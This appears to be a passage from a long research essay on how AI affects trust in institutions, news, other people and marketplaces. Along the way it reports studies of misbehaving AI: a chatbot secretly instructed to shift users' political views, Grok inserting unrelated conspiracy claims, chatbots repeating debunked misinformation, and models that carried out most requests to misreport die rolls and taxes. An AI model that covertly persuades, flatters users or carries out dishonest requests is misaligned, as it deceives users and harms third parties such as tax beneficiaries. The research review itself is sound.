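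Costello and colleagues also looked for later effects. Two months after the first attempt on Trump, when police caught another gunman on his property, people who had gone through the debunking conversation had about half the odds of saying that most people would never learn the truth about the new incident. The Kirk study was less encouraging. A month later, its participants were no less suspicious than others about a shooting at a Michigan church, though they scored about 3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, including that governments conceal their part in harming their own citizens. That last belief is close to distrust of government. But the estimate is only just statistically significant, and group assignment may have affected who returned for the second survey.

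The most direct trials have been about elections. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, tested "prebunking", or warning people about a false claim and refuting it before they meet it in full. Before the 2024 American election, 4,293 registered voters read an AI-written article that either prebunked a rumour about the election or discussed returning to the workplace. All of them then read a persuasive article promoting the rumour.

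On a scale from 0 to 10, confidence that ballots across the country would be counted accurately fell from 6.62 to 6.25 among people who had read about offices, and from 6.69 to 6.52 among those who had read the prebunk. The prebunk therefore prevented about half of the damage from the rumour, but it did not increase trust. A week later, the difference in confidence between the two groups was no longer significant, though those who had read the prebunk still believed the rumour less. Prebunks that humans had reviewed worked no better than those the AI had written alone.

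In a larger trial, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, gave similar material to 5,432 voters, mostly as a chatbot conversation but as an article for one participant in ten. Both formats reduced belief in rumours, and the reduction persisted after the election. Trust in elections rose before election day, perhaps more with the chatbot, but the article group was too small for a precise comparison. The gain in trust shrank after the result. Linegar and colleagues point to the "winner effect", in which supporters of the winning side become more confident that the count was fair. The partisan reversal in trust in Washington is similar, and far larger than any effect a short conversation has produced.

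Conversations with chatbots can also change views of other people. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues studied 1,224 people who believed antisemitic conspiracy theories (*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*). Belief fell, and participants who had started with an unfavourable view of Jews became warmer toward them. Warmth toward one group is not the same as generalized trust, but believing an accusation against a whole people can lead someone to distrust strangers who belong to it.

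### Errors under someone else's name

A chatbot that gets a fact wrong may damage trust in an institution that had nothing to do with the mistake. The European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC examined this risk in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Journalists from 22 broadcasters judged about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, and serious problems with sources, such as missing, misleading or wrong attributions, in about 31%. The broadcasters have an interest in the result because they compete with chatbots for audiences. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

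Newer models still make mistakes. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated the misinformation, even after Full Fact had published corrections. The test doesn't show how often chatbots err on ordinary questions, because claims that are fooling people are hard cases, but these are also the claims a worried person is most likely to ask about.

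Suppose a newspaper gets 95% of its facts right, but chatbots introduce errors into 10% of what they attribute to it. A reader who meets the newspaper only through chatbots will find it right about 86% of the time (0.95 × 0.9), and will trust it less than it deserves. If the newspaper improves its own accuracy to 99%, that reader will still find it right only about 89% of the time, so the newspaper cannot recover the missing trust by becoming more accurate.

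Readers could avoid this by checking the original source. According to the Reuters Institute, only 9% of people in the countries surveyed use chatbots for news, and 4% say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the news source, which is nearly half of the users. For search engines, 19% of people say they always or often click through. People who click through from chatbots are also more likely than search users to do so to verify the news. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate a good habit, so the true rate is probably lower.

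Chatbots also act as fact-checkers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people rated their trust in headlines with and without a chatbot's verdict. Correct verdicts had medium to large effects on trust, and wrong verdicts had smaller effects in the wrong direction. When the verdict was inconclusive, trust generally fell, even in true headlines.

This creates an awkward choice for developers. A chatbot that guesses when it lacks reliable information will sometimes confidently mislead people. Expressing uncertainty is more honest, but users may take "I can't confirm this" to mean that the story is doubtful. It is probably better for the chatbot to explain why it can't confirm something, for example because the event happened an hour ago and only one outlet has reported it.

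### Slant, real and suspected

A company could also slant its chatbot on purpose. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. The claims were so out of place that people noticed. Velez and colleagues tested whether a subtler attempt would work.

The researchers built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After giving participants four weeks to get used to it, they gave some of them a version secretly instructed to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. For eight weeks, it did so whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. At the end, some of those who had used an ordinary version had one openly persuasive conversation on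 the same subject.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single open conversation. Opinion on a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month shifted by about 1 percentage point with hidden persuasion, which could be chance, and by 21 points with the open conversation. The hidden version had few opportunities to persuade. It raised the subject in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested questions to the service. Participants who encountered it more often were no more persuaded.

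People whose chatbot had secret instructions to change their politics rated it as slightly more biased than other participants rated theirs and were slightly less willing to recommend it, but their trust in it did not differ measurably. Such a chatbot deserves less trust than one without those instructions, so at least some of their trust was unwarranted.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that a company could quietly convert a population on a single issue. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because a user who asks whether the mayor is corrupt has already raised the subject. The answer is then more like the open conversation than the hidden hints, and a slant in it could matter more. Such questions are uncommon. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures that put elections or voting at about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and politics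 and social issues more broadly at about 6%.

The same scarcity limits how much good chatbots can do. Researchers arranged the conversations in the conspiracy experiments, but a believer at home has little reason to ask a chatbot to prove them wrong. If one believer in 20 had such a conversation and their belief fell by 7 points on a 100-point scale, average belief among all believers would fall by 0.35 points.

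Suspicion of political bias also matters. In the British election survey, 62% of those who had used chatbots for political information and gave a view thought the chatbot neutral, and the rest were split fairly evenly on which way it leaned. Fewer people may see chatbots as neutral if politicians start to attack them as partisan. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that a chatbot trying to correct people's economic misconceptions persuades them less when they think it is politically biased. A politician could therefore make an accurate chatbot less persuasive by calling it biased, as politicians have long done with newspapers.

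Users may also trust AI less after a chatbot disagrees with them. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) gave chatbots a political identity and had some of them argue against what people expected from that side. This reduced polarization, but people who talked to these chatbots trusted AI less afterwards than people whose own side's chatbot had agreed with them. Together with the finding that people trusted AI more after it had misled them, this suggests that a company that trained its chatbot to maximize users' trust could end up with one that flatters them.

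Other evidence suggests that AI can increase trust in news. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study in which people with strong conspiracy beliefs responded well to news chatbots that gave balanced accounts. In *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), readers found headlines more trustworthy after an AI removed partisan slant from them, and the effect was about twice as large among people with low trust in the media as among those with high trust. That could help newspapers reach sceptical readers. But neutral wording can also make a false story easier to believe, so the added trust is warranted only if the article is accurate.

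### Doubt about what is real

AI also produces images and videos that look like news, which may lower trust in genuine news as well. Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025), in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, tested how such doubt affects a reputable newspaper. With the German daily *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, they showed randomly chosen readers how hard it is to tell real photographs from AI-generated ones.

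The exercise raised readers' concern about misinformation by 0.3 standard deviations and lowered their trust in news, including the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, by 0.1. But daily visits to the paper's website and app rose by 2.5%, and five months later the share of subscribers who had stayed was 1.1% higher, meaning about a third fewer had left.

Coleman's *p* helps explain why people would read more of something they trust less. Suppose a reader thinks a picture in the newspaper has a 95% chance of being genuine, and a picture from an unknown account has an 80% chance. After the exercise, the estimates fall to 90% and 50%. The newspaper's advantage has grown from 15 points to 40, so the newspaper is more useful to the reader even though they trust it less. In this case lower trust in news is not a sign of harm. The fall may even be warranted, if readers had been too sure they could spot a fake.

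However, the participants already read a respected newspaper, and many paid for it. Someone who trusts no outlet has no such source to turn to and may doubt everything. That response is most likely where trust in news is lowest, so the German result is a poor guide to those places.

General doubt also helps the guilty, because a politician caught on a recording can say that AI made it. This excuse becomes more plausible as people learn more about AI fakes. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested such excuses in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of real scandals and then read a response that the researchers had written for the politician. Claiming that the story was false or misleading won back more support than apologizing or keeping silent, and this held across party lines. The claim worked against written reports but mostly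 failed against video, and it did not lower general trust in the media. The experiments took place before convincing AI video was common, so such claims may now work better against video.

People who want to know whether such a recording is genuine may well ask a chatbot. Suppose it correctly identifies 80% of fake pictures and 80% of genuine ones, and that 95 of every 100 news pictures people ask about are genuine. It will flag 4 of the 5 fakes, but it will also flag 19 genuine pictures, so more than four fifths of the pictures it calls fake will be genuine. Each of these mistakes could make an honest news outlet look dishonest or give a dishonest politician an excuse to dismiss real evidence. A chatbot could do better by looking for the original, checking who published it and when, and telling the user if it cannot find out.

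## When a machine writes or decides on another person's behalf

Doubt about who wrote a message can lower trust between two people, much as doubt about whether a picture is genuine can lower trust in a newspaper. A tenant who received a warm, careful letter from a landlord could once assume that the landlord had taken some trouble over it. Now the landlord may have spent five seconds asking an AI to write it. The landlord may be as honest as before and only seem less so, or may behave worse when a machine does the writing. Researchers have tested both possibilities in experiments.

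### Who wrote this message?

Suppose a share *f* of the messages someone receives is machine-made, and the reader catches a share *d* of those. Human messages then make up 1 − *f* of the total, and uncaught machine-made ones make up *f*(1 − *d*). The probability that an uncaught message is human is

(1 − *f*) / (1 − *f* + *f*(1 − *d*))

If a reader catches half of the machine-made messages and never flags a human one by mistake, the chance that an unflagged message was written by a person is 89% when a fifth of all messages are machine-made, but 67% when half are. People who write every word themselves therefore come under more suspicion as others use AI more.

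The formula overestimates the reader, because it assumes that they never mistake a human message for a machine-made one. According to *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024), most people cannot reliably tell AI text from human text, and they often rely on false clues such as wordiness or grammatical errors. A reader who flags half of all messages at random catches half of the machine-made ones, but the share of human messages among the rest stays the same, at 80% when *f* is 0.2 and 50% when it is 0.5.

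AI use is evidence of dishonesty only if dishonest people use AI more than honest people do. A landlord who struggles to write English may use AI to tell a tenant, truthfully, that the plumber is coming on Tuesday, and a fraudster can write lies by hand. Suppose 90% of landlords are honest, and 40% of the honest ones and 60% of the dishonest ones write with AI. Learning that a landlord used AI should then lower the tenant's estimate of *p*, the probability that the landlord proves trustworthy, from 0.90 to about 0.86. If both groups use AI equally often, the estimate shouldn't change.

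Even so, AI makes a landlord's kind letter weaker evidence that the landlord cares. Writing one used to take time that an indifferent landlord would not spend. When anyone can produce one in seconds, the tenant should give the letter less weight and pay more attention to whether the plumber turns up.

### Hosts whose profiles look AI-written

Jakesch, French and colleagues studied this suspicion in *AI-Mediated Communication* (2019), before ChatGPT existed. They asked Americans to imagine choosing a host on a site like Airbnb, read short profiles, and rate the hosts' trustworthiness from 0 to 100. Real hosts had written all the profiles, but the researchers told some participants that an AI system had generated them.

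Participants who believed that AI had written every host profile gave an average trust rating of 66.6, the same as those who believed that the hosts had written them. Trust fell only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture. In one experiment, 208 people rated profiles that earlier readers had found typical of either AI or human writing. Participants who thought hosts had written everything rated the AI-like profiles 1.8 points higher than the human-like ones. Those who expected a mixture rated the AI-like profiles 1.3 points lower when the profiles had no labels, 2.5 points lower when they had labels, and 3.2 points lower when participants had to guess who wrote each profile before rating the host. Jakesch and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in *Blade Runner*.

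These penalties are small. Participants also rated profiles they thought were definitely human-written 16.6 points higher than those they thought were definitely AI-generated. That gap probably overstates the effect of suspicion, because someone who already distrusts a host may be quicker to suspect that AI wrote the profile. Participants also had nothing at stake, since nobody booked a room. In their comments, they complained that AI profiles lacked emotion or that the host was lazy, but seldom that the profiles were inaccurate. One wrote that the host's laziness "makes me question what else they'll be lazy about".

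The first result suggests that the penalty might disappear once every host uses AI, because using it would no longer set anyone apart. But hosts had written the supposedly AI-written profiles themselves, and participants still rated the more appealing ones about 18 points above the others. If one program wrote every profile, guests might find it harder to tell a careful host from a careless one.

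Researchers have since found a similar penalty in chats, online dating and email. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) describes an email experiment in which trust fell further the more people thought AI had contributed to a message. The paper's own study found no such change for text messages, so the penalty may depend on how much care people expect to go into a message.

### Being suspected and being helped

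Suspecting that someone uses AI can have the opposite effect of talking to someone who does. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, had 219 pairs of online workers discuss a policy issue in a messaging app. They randomly gave some participants Google's "smart replies", short suggested answers that a user can send with one tap. Participants did not know whether their partner had them.

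The more participants believed that their partner was using smart replies, the less cooperative they thought the partner was and the less close they felt. Their guesses were poor, with a correlation of only 0.22 between suspected and actual use, so some people were judged more harshly for help they had not used. Actual use made partners seem more cooperative and made participants feel closer to them. The evidence of cause and effect is stronger for actual use, because access to smart replies was assigned at random, whereas participants may have suspected AI use because they already disliked their partner.

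In a second experiment, with 291 pairs, conversations became more negative when the researchers supplied negative suggestions than when they supplied positive ones or Google's own.

Hidden AI help can therefore improve people's opinion of one another, but the improvement is only partly warranted, since some of the warmth came from Google's software. People whose partners used more smart replies did write more positive messages themselves, so some of the goodwill was warranted. Hohenstein and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people blamed the AI for part of a failed conversation that they would otherwise have blamed on their partner. But smart replies are only short phrases, and a model that writes a whole apology conceals much more about the sender.

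### When ChatGPT makes the decision

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 3,552 people, of whom 2,905 played games for money and 647 tried to tell ChatGPT's decisions from human ones. In each pair of players, ChatGPT could decide for one of them, who still received whatever the game paid, so anyone who treated ChatGPT badly was taking money from a person.

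Participants played five games. In a simplified trust game, the first player could send either nothing or two units of money, which tripled to six. In the ultimatum game, one player proposed how to split ten units and the other could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the players did better if both cooperated than if both defected, but each could gain by defecting. In the stag hunt, cooperating paid best if the partner also cooperated and worst if the partner did not. In the coordination game, both players picked one of five planets and earned more if their choices matched.

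Players who knew which kind of partner they had made a separate decision for each. The table gives the averages.

| Decision | Facing a person | Facing ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Sent money in the trust game | 74% | 62% |
| Amount returned in the trust game, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperated in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
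| Picked the most popular planet | 69% | 60% |

People trusted, shared and cooperated less with ChatGPT in every game. An index combining all their decisions fell from 0.69 to 0.65 when ChatGPT was randomly assigned to decide for the other player, and from 0.71 to 0.63 when the other player had chosen to delegate to it. The drop was not significantly smaller among people who had used ChatGPT before, or when ChatGPT was personalized with its owner's answers to seven questions, such as whether they preferred fairness or efficiency.

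The effect on players' payoffs depends on whether ChatGPT's own decisions are counted. *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, estimated that decisions aimed at ChatGPT would earn players 4.74 units on average, against 5.06 for decisions aimed at people. That is a loss of about 6%, ranging from 3% in the prisoner's dilemma to 10% in the ultimatum game. The journal version drops the 6% figure and adds the effect of ChatGPT's own decisions. ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt and made generous offers in the ultimatum game, so average payoffs in those three games were higher with ChatGPT than without it. Payoffs were lower in the coordination game, where ChatGPT rarely picked the most popular planet.

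People's distrust of ChatGPT was therefore partly mistaken. In the stag hunt, the 30% who refused to cooperate with it earned 5 units instead of 8. But in the trust game, ChatGPT often sent money and returned little, so people had good reason not to send it any. Players could not learn this during the experiment because they got no feedback between games.

When players did not know whether ChatGPT or a person was deciding, the index was 0.71, no lower than with a known human partner. They expected many others to delegate, yet they treated the unknown partner like a person. In the Airbnb study, by contrast, expecting a mix of human-written and AI-written profiles lowered trust in some of them, probably because participants had text to be suspicious of, while these players had no information about their partner.

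The raters' results fit that explanation. When they saw only the decisions, they did no better than chance in four of the five games. When they also saw written reasons, they beat chance in four games, because ChatGPT's reasons were more technical than people's. The ChatGPT version was from January 2023, and current models write more naturally, so the raters' advantage has probably shrunk.

### Whether delegating makes people less honest

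If people behave worse when an AI acts for them, some distrust of people who use one is warranted. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling task. Participants saw ten rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point reported, so they could earn more by lying. In the first study, 597 Americans either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program.

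About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest. Among people who gave the program explicit rules, such as what to report for a roll of two, about 75% asked for honest reports. That share fell to about 50% among people who picked example data to train the program, and to about 15% among people who set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, found almost the same percentages. Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions let people profit from a lie without having to ask for it explicitly.

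The 15% figure probably makes people look less honest than they are. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so someone choosing at random would have picked it about 14% of the time. But the main findings held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of classifying people as honest or dishonest. The stakes were also low, at most 60 cents.

People usually instruct AI assistants in ordinary language, which seems to lead to less cheating than setting a dial does. When 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human agent and an AI, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants did not ask for significantly more of it from the AI than from the human. In a later tax study, participants owed 35% of their earnings to the Red Cross. They asked human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and AI agents to declare 82.9%.

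The larger difference was in how often the agents complied. Human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests to cheat as much as possible, even though they earned more by complying. The AI models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carried out about 60% in the tax task and 95% in the die task. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's message worked best at stopping the models. Most of them largely ignored a general reminder about fairness. Companies have since replaced these models, and newer ones may refuse more often.

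None of this affects an honest landlord who uses AI to correct spelling, but one who tells an agent to "get the best deal" is closer to the participants with the dial. Köbis and colleagues mention a rent-setting program, advertised as a way to find every opportunity to raise prices, that fixed prices illegally. Landlords could benefit from such a program without asking anyone to break the law.

Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game where a group must pay enough into a shared fund to avoid a likely loss for everyone. The agent's design matters more than whether people delegate, because an honest rule set in advance may help them keep to a good intention, while a vague goal may help them avoid noticing a bad one.

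### Admitting it or hiding it

People who use AI to write have a reason to keep quiet about it. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* describes 13 experiments with more than 5,000 people by two of the university's professors, Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann. People who admitted to using AI were consistently trusted less. Schilke and Reimann attribute this to a loss of legitimacy, meaning that AI use seems less proper. Trust fell by about the same amount whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. It fell less among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate. It fell more when a third party exposed the AI use than when users disclosed it themselves.

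Suppose a tenant's trust in a landlord falls by 4 points if the landlord admits using AI and by 8 if the tenant finds out. Hiding it then loses less trust on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one half, which it often will be if tenants cannot recognize AI text. Players in the ChatGPT experiment delegated 41% of decisions when nobody would know and 38% when their partner would, so some of them seem to have reasoned this way.

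A landlord who hides their use of AI gets all the benefit, but other landlords may bear some of the harm. A tenant who discovers that one landlord's heartfelt letter came from a machine will raise their estimate of *f*, the share of messages that are machine-made, and read the next landlord's letter more suspiciously. Landlords may not see it this way, because people have different expectations for their own use of AI and for other people's, according to *Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (2023).

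The best solution is probably for writers to disclose how they used AI. *Human 2.0?*, a review of the research, concludes that people react less to AI itself than to the sense that someone has outsourced personal effort. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not it carried an AI label, but thought that writers who had used AI were less qualified and had made less effort. A landlord could therefore give a tenant more information than a bare label would by writing, "I decided what to say and used AI to correct my English."

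It is not yet clear whether this kind of wording works. Prajod and Cools (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, showed 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a one-line disclosure or a detailed one, and concluded that not every disclosure lowers trust. That sample is too small to establish which wording is best. Dvorak and colleagues suggest combining disclosure with measures that give people reason to trust AI, such as rigorous independent testing. This would help most where distrust of the AI is mistaken, as it was in the stag hunt.

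### Habits toward strangers

Most of these experiments put each participant through a single short session, often with no chance to learn from the results. They show people's first reactions to AI, but not whether a year of AI-written messages changes how someone treats a stranger. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted people in general, but used the answers to help explain the ratings of hosts, not to test whether the experience had changed that trust.

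In *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues gave 675 people about ten rounds to learn in a modified trust game. In each round, a player called the selector could keep 10 points or invest them with one of two candidates, who would receive 30. The selector met new candidates every round and exchanged a message with each before choosing. In some groups, half the candidates were GPT-4o bots, and the selectors did not know this.

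The bots returned 19.1 points on average and the humans 11.4. Selectors did not learn to tell the two apart, even though the bots' messages were more than twice as long, so they did not prefer the bots and attributed some of the bots' generosity to humans. By the last round analysed, selectors expected a human candidate to return 13.7 points, but humans returned 9.7, less than the 10 the selector had invested. Selectors in groups without bots judged their partners accurately. So hidden AI led selectors to trust people more than they deserved, as smart replies may also have done on a smaller scale.

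In a second study, the researchers told everyone that some candidates might be bots, and labelled each candidate in half of the groups. Selectors who saw labels chose humans in 59% of their investments in the first two rounds, but chose bots 58% of the time in the last five. Their initial avoidance of bots therefore faded once they could see results. However, labelling did not significantly reduce selectors' excessive trust in humans. The bots acted for themselves, so it is unclear from this study whether a person whose AI behaves well would earn trust in the same way.

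Teixeira, Shergill and Laban (2026) argue in *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* that what people learn from dealing with chatbots carries over into their dealings with one another. If so, it is worrying that people cheat about three times as much when dealing with a machine as when dealing with a person, a finding the collective-risk paper cites. For *Social Media Clones*, Liu, Shirvani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 social media users about AI copies of themselves that could, for example, turn down invitations for them. The users liked the convenience but expected such copies to make people online more sceptical. They also tended to act more like their copies to avoid awkward differences.

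There is little sign of such spillover so far. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, human candidates returned about as much in groups with hidden bots as in groups without them, though they had only nine rounds to change their behavior. In the ChatGPT experiment, players who didn't know whether their partner was a person or a machine treated it as they would a person. But they had formed that habit when almost all their partners were people. After years in which half their partners were machines, they might treat an unknown partner more like ChatGPT, and a human partner would then receive the lower offers and weaker trust meant for a machine.

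## Ratings, guarantees and AI experts in markets

Online marketplaces made dealing with strangers routine long before chatbots existed. Someone who buys an old postcard on eBay pays a stranger for an item they haven't handled, and it nearly always arrives. If good experiences with strangers make people more trusting, marketplaces should have made their users more trusting by now. Whether they have depends partly on why buyers think sellers deliver.

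### Trust and assurance

In *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (1994), Toshio and Midori Yamagishi distinguished two reasons a buyer might expect a seller to be honest. Assurance is the belief that the seller will behave because cheating would leave them worse off. Trust, in their sense, is a favourable reading of incomplete information about the seller. Both raise a buyer's estimate of *p*, the probability that the seller proves trustworthy, but only trust survives where nobody punishes cheats. Suppose two people both put *p* at 0.95 on a site that expels dishonest sellers. Off the site, one would put it at 0.9 for a stranger and the other at 0.5. They behave identically on the site, so their purchases there don't show how much either of them trusts people in general.

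People can also get assurance from long relationships. The sociologists Cheshire and Cook (2004) describe an experiment by Peter Kollock in which some traders knew the true value of the goods and others learned it only after negotiating. The less informed traders tended to stay with partners who had not lied to them, although new partners might have offered better deals. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe, in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, found that highly trusting people formed such partnerships less often. Generalized trust is therefore useful in practice, because staying with a known partner is safe but can mean missing a better price elsewhere.

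A marketplace lets the shopkeeper stop relying on the cousin without becoming more trusting. In *Online Trust, Trustworthiness, or Assurance?* (2011), Cheshire warns against relying too much on assurance to replace trust between people. As with policing in the crowding-out view, a guaranteed refund means the buyer doesn't need to judge the seller. In Contexts' *On the Sharing Economy*, Paolo Parigi and Karen Cook argue that online profiles and ratings remove the "strangeness" of strangers. That makes a night in someone's spare room less frightening, but trusting a host with 200 good reviews doesn't mean trusting strangers in general.

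### What a good record is worth

On eBay, buyers and sellers could rate each other +1, 0 or −1 after a sale, and bidders saw each seller's positive ratings minus the negative ones. Such ratings keep sellers honest only if a good record earns them more than cheating would. Newcomers also have to sell at some disadvantage, or a cheat could escape a bad record by registering under a new name.

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured the disadvantage new sellers face. One of them, John Swanson, an established dealer in vintage postcards, prepared matched pairs of lots. One lot in each pair, chosen at random, went on sale under his usual identity and the other under a new one. Buyers would pay more for the lots sold under his usual identity, and the difference was 8.1% of the selling price. If buyers expected Swanson to deliver 99% of the time,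 expected to lose everything to a cheat, and neither liked nor disliked risk, the gap implies that they gave the unknown sellers about a 91% chance of delivering. In a further test with new sellers, one or two negative ratings made no difference to what buyers would pay.

Jiao and Przepiorka (2021) pooled 107 studies of peer-to-peer markets and confirmed that a good record helps sellers, though the size of the effect varies widely. *Reputation effects in peer-to-peer online markets* (2023), a Utrecht University thesis, argues that any one seller's record matters less if the rating system attracts and keeps mostly honest sellers. A small premium for a good record therefore doesn't have to mean that ratings are failing.

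Ratings can hide large differences between sellers, however. Resnick and Zeckhauser had earlier found that only 1% of the feedback eBay sellers received was negative, and that about half of buyers left no feedback. Suppose one seller lets down 10% of customers and another 2%. If half of the satisfied customers leave praise but only a tenth of the disappointed ones complain, the first seller will have about 98% positive ratings and the second 99.6%, a gap of less than two points instead of eight.

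Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, argue that eBay's ratings are biased and that buyers also judge the whole site by a single deal, so one bad seller drives customers away from the others. They built a measure of seller quality that buyers could not see, and showed in a controlled experiment that a platform gains by giving better sellers priority. An AI system could similarly score sellers using evidence that public ratings leave out. Buyers would probably listen to it. Anthony, Masone and Smith found in *Internet Exchange and Forms of Trust* that buyers in an experimental marketplace were more likely to trust vendors when the information about them came from an institution. But buyers cannot check a hidden score, and a platform that earns more from some sellers has a reason to distort it in their favor.

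AI may also make public ratings less reliable, because it can write convincing fake reviews at almost no cost. If 90% of honest sellers have an excellent record, but fake reviews let 60% of dishonest ones get one too, seeing such a record should raise *p* only from 0.6 to 0.69. Coleman's discerning adviser, who approved only 10% of dishonest firms, raised it to 0.93. Honest sellers also lose, because their good records become weaker evidence that they are honest.

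### Trusting people who are different

Ratings can direct trust toward people whom users would otherwise pass over. Abrahao, Parigi and colleagues invited 100,000 American users of the home-rental site Airbnb to play a version of the trust game, and 8,906 signed up (*Reputation offsets trust judgments based on social biases among Airbnb users*, 2017). Each player had 100 credits to keep or divide among five people. Players saw each person's age group, gender, marital status and home state, along with a star rating and number of reviews. The researchers invented all five profiles, which let them control how closely each one resembled the player.

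When records were similar, players sent less to people who were less like them. But when one of the least similar people had a better record than the rest, that person received about 15 credits more than the person most like the player. A worse record cost a dissimilar person about 6 credits.

Players who disliked risk sent 4 to 8 fewer credits than others to the person with the better record, but about as many to the other profiles. A good rating raises the chance that the other person will repay trust but doesn't reduce the possible loss, so cautious people may need a refund guarantee more than a higher rating.

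Real bookings show the same pattern. In a million requests to stay, hosts with better ratings and more reviews attracted guests who differed from them more in age and gender. This makes it less likely that the experimental result arose because participants were playing with credits. However, an Airbnb employee analysed the company's data, and outsiders cannot check it. The experiment also left out race, which past research has found matters a great deal to trust. According to *Tackling Peer-to-Peer Discrimination in the Sharing Economy*, ratings often reflect the biases of the people who give them. If guests give minority hosts lower ratings out of prejudice, an AI that recommends hosts by rating will pass on that prejudice while appearing neutral.

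### Whether marketplaces make people more trusting

The Airbnb players trusted specific people with specific records. *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* (Kuwabara, 2015) tested whether people carry that trust over to strangers without records. In the first experiment, 101 students hired workers online over several days. In each round, they had 10 points and chose how many hours of work to buy, knowing that the worker could earn more by doing a bad job. One group had contracts that would fine a bad worker with 90% probability. Another group saw ratings, a third kept the same worker, and a fourth had no protection. A program secretly played every worker and always did good work. After eight rounds, everyone moved to a market with new workers and no protection.

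Students with contracts bought almost the full 10 hours every time, but after the contracts ended they bought fewer hours than students who had never had any protection. Students who had seen ratings bought about 1.6 hours more than the unprotected group, and those who had kept one worker were no different from it.

Kuwabara's explanation is that people protected by a contract credit the worker's honesty to the fine, not to the worker. Ratings leave some risk, and people who take it and do well come to see themselves as trusting. A second experiment weakened the contracts until they produced as much trust as ratings did, but the ratings group still trusted more after the protection ended. In a survey a day or two later, it scored 5.0 out of 7 on generalized trust, compared with 4.1 for the contract group. Because the survey compared only these two groups, it can't show whether ratings raised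 trust or contracts lowered it.

Outside the laboratory the effect is harder to find. Kuwabara also had 475 eBay users play a trust game, and active users were no more trusting than inactive ones. Users with more positive ratings trusted more only if they had just reported their scores and thought about how they had earned them. In an earlier study that Kuwabara cites, Iris Bohnet and Steffen Huck had people play with real partners. When the ratings disappeared, trust returned to the level of people who had never had them. Their system tracked only one previous round, and cooperation rarely exceeded 50%, so the ratings may have been too weak for anyone to learn that strangers were honest.

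Contracts reduced trust among Kuwabara's students, whereas better legal institutions made traders more trusting afterwards in the market experiment in Italy and Kosovo. This may be because better institutions meant that traders met fewer cheats, while Kuwabara's students met none under any rule, so contracts could only change how they explained their experience. Enforcement may therefore raise trust in strangers where it reduces cheating, and lower it where most people would have behaved honestly anyway. This is a guess, because the two experiments differed in many other ways.

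If the guess is right, an AI system that settles every dispute and refunds every loss would increase generalized trust most in markets full of fraud. In an honest market, it could lead buyers to think that sellers behave only because the system monitors them. The system may still be worth having there, since the refunds are real and the effect on trust is uncertain. Someone who can't afford to lose £200 gains more from getting it back than from coming to trust sellers.

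### Experts whose work buyers cannot judge

Ratings help least when customers can't judge a service even after receiving it. A driver whose car runs again does not know whether it needed a new gearbox. Economists call such services credence goods. They include many of the things people now ask AI about, such as medical treatment and investments.

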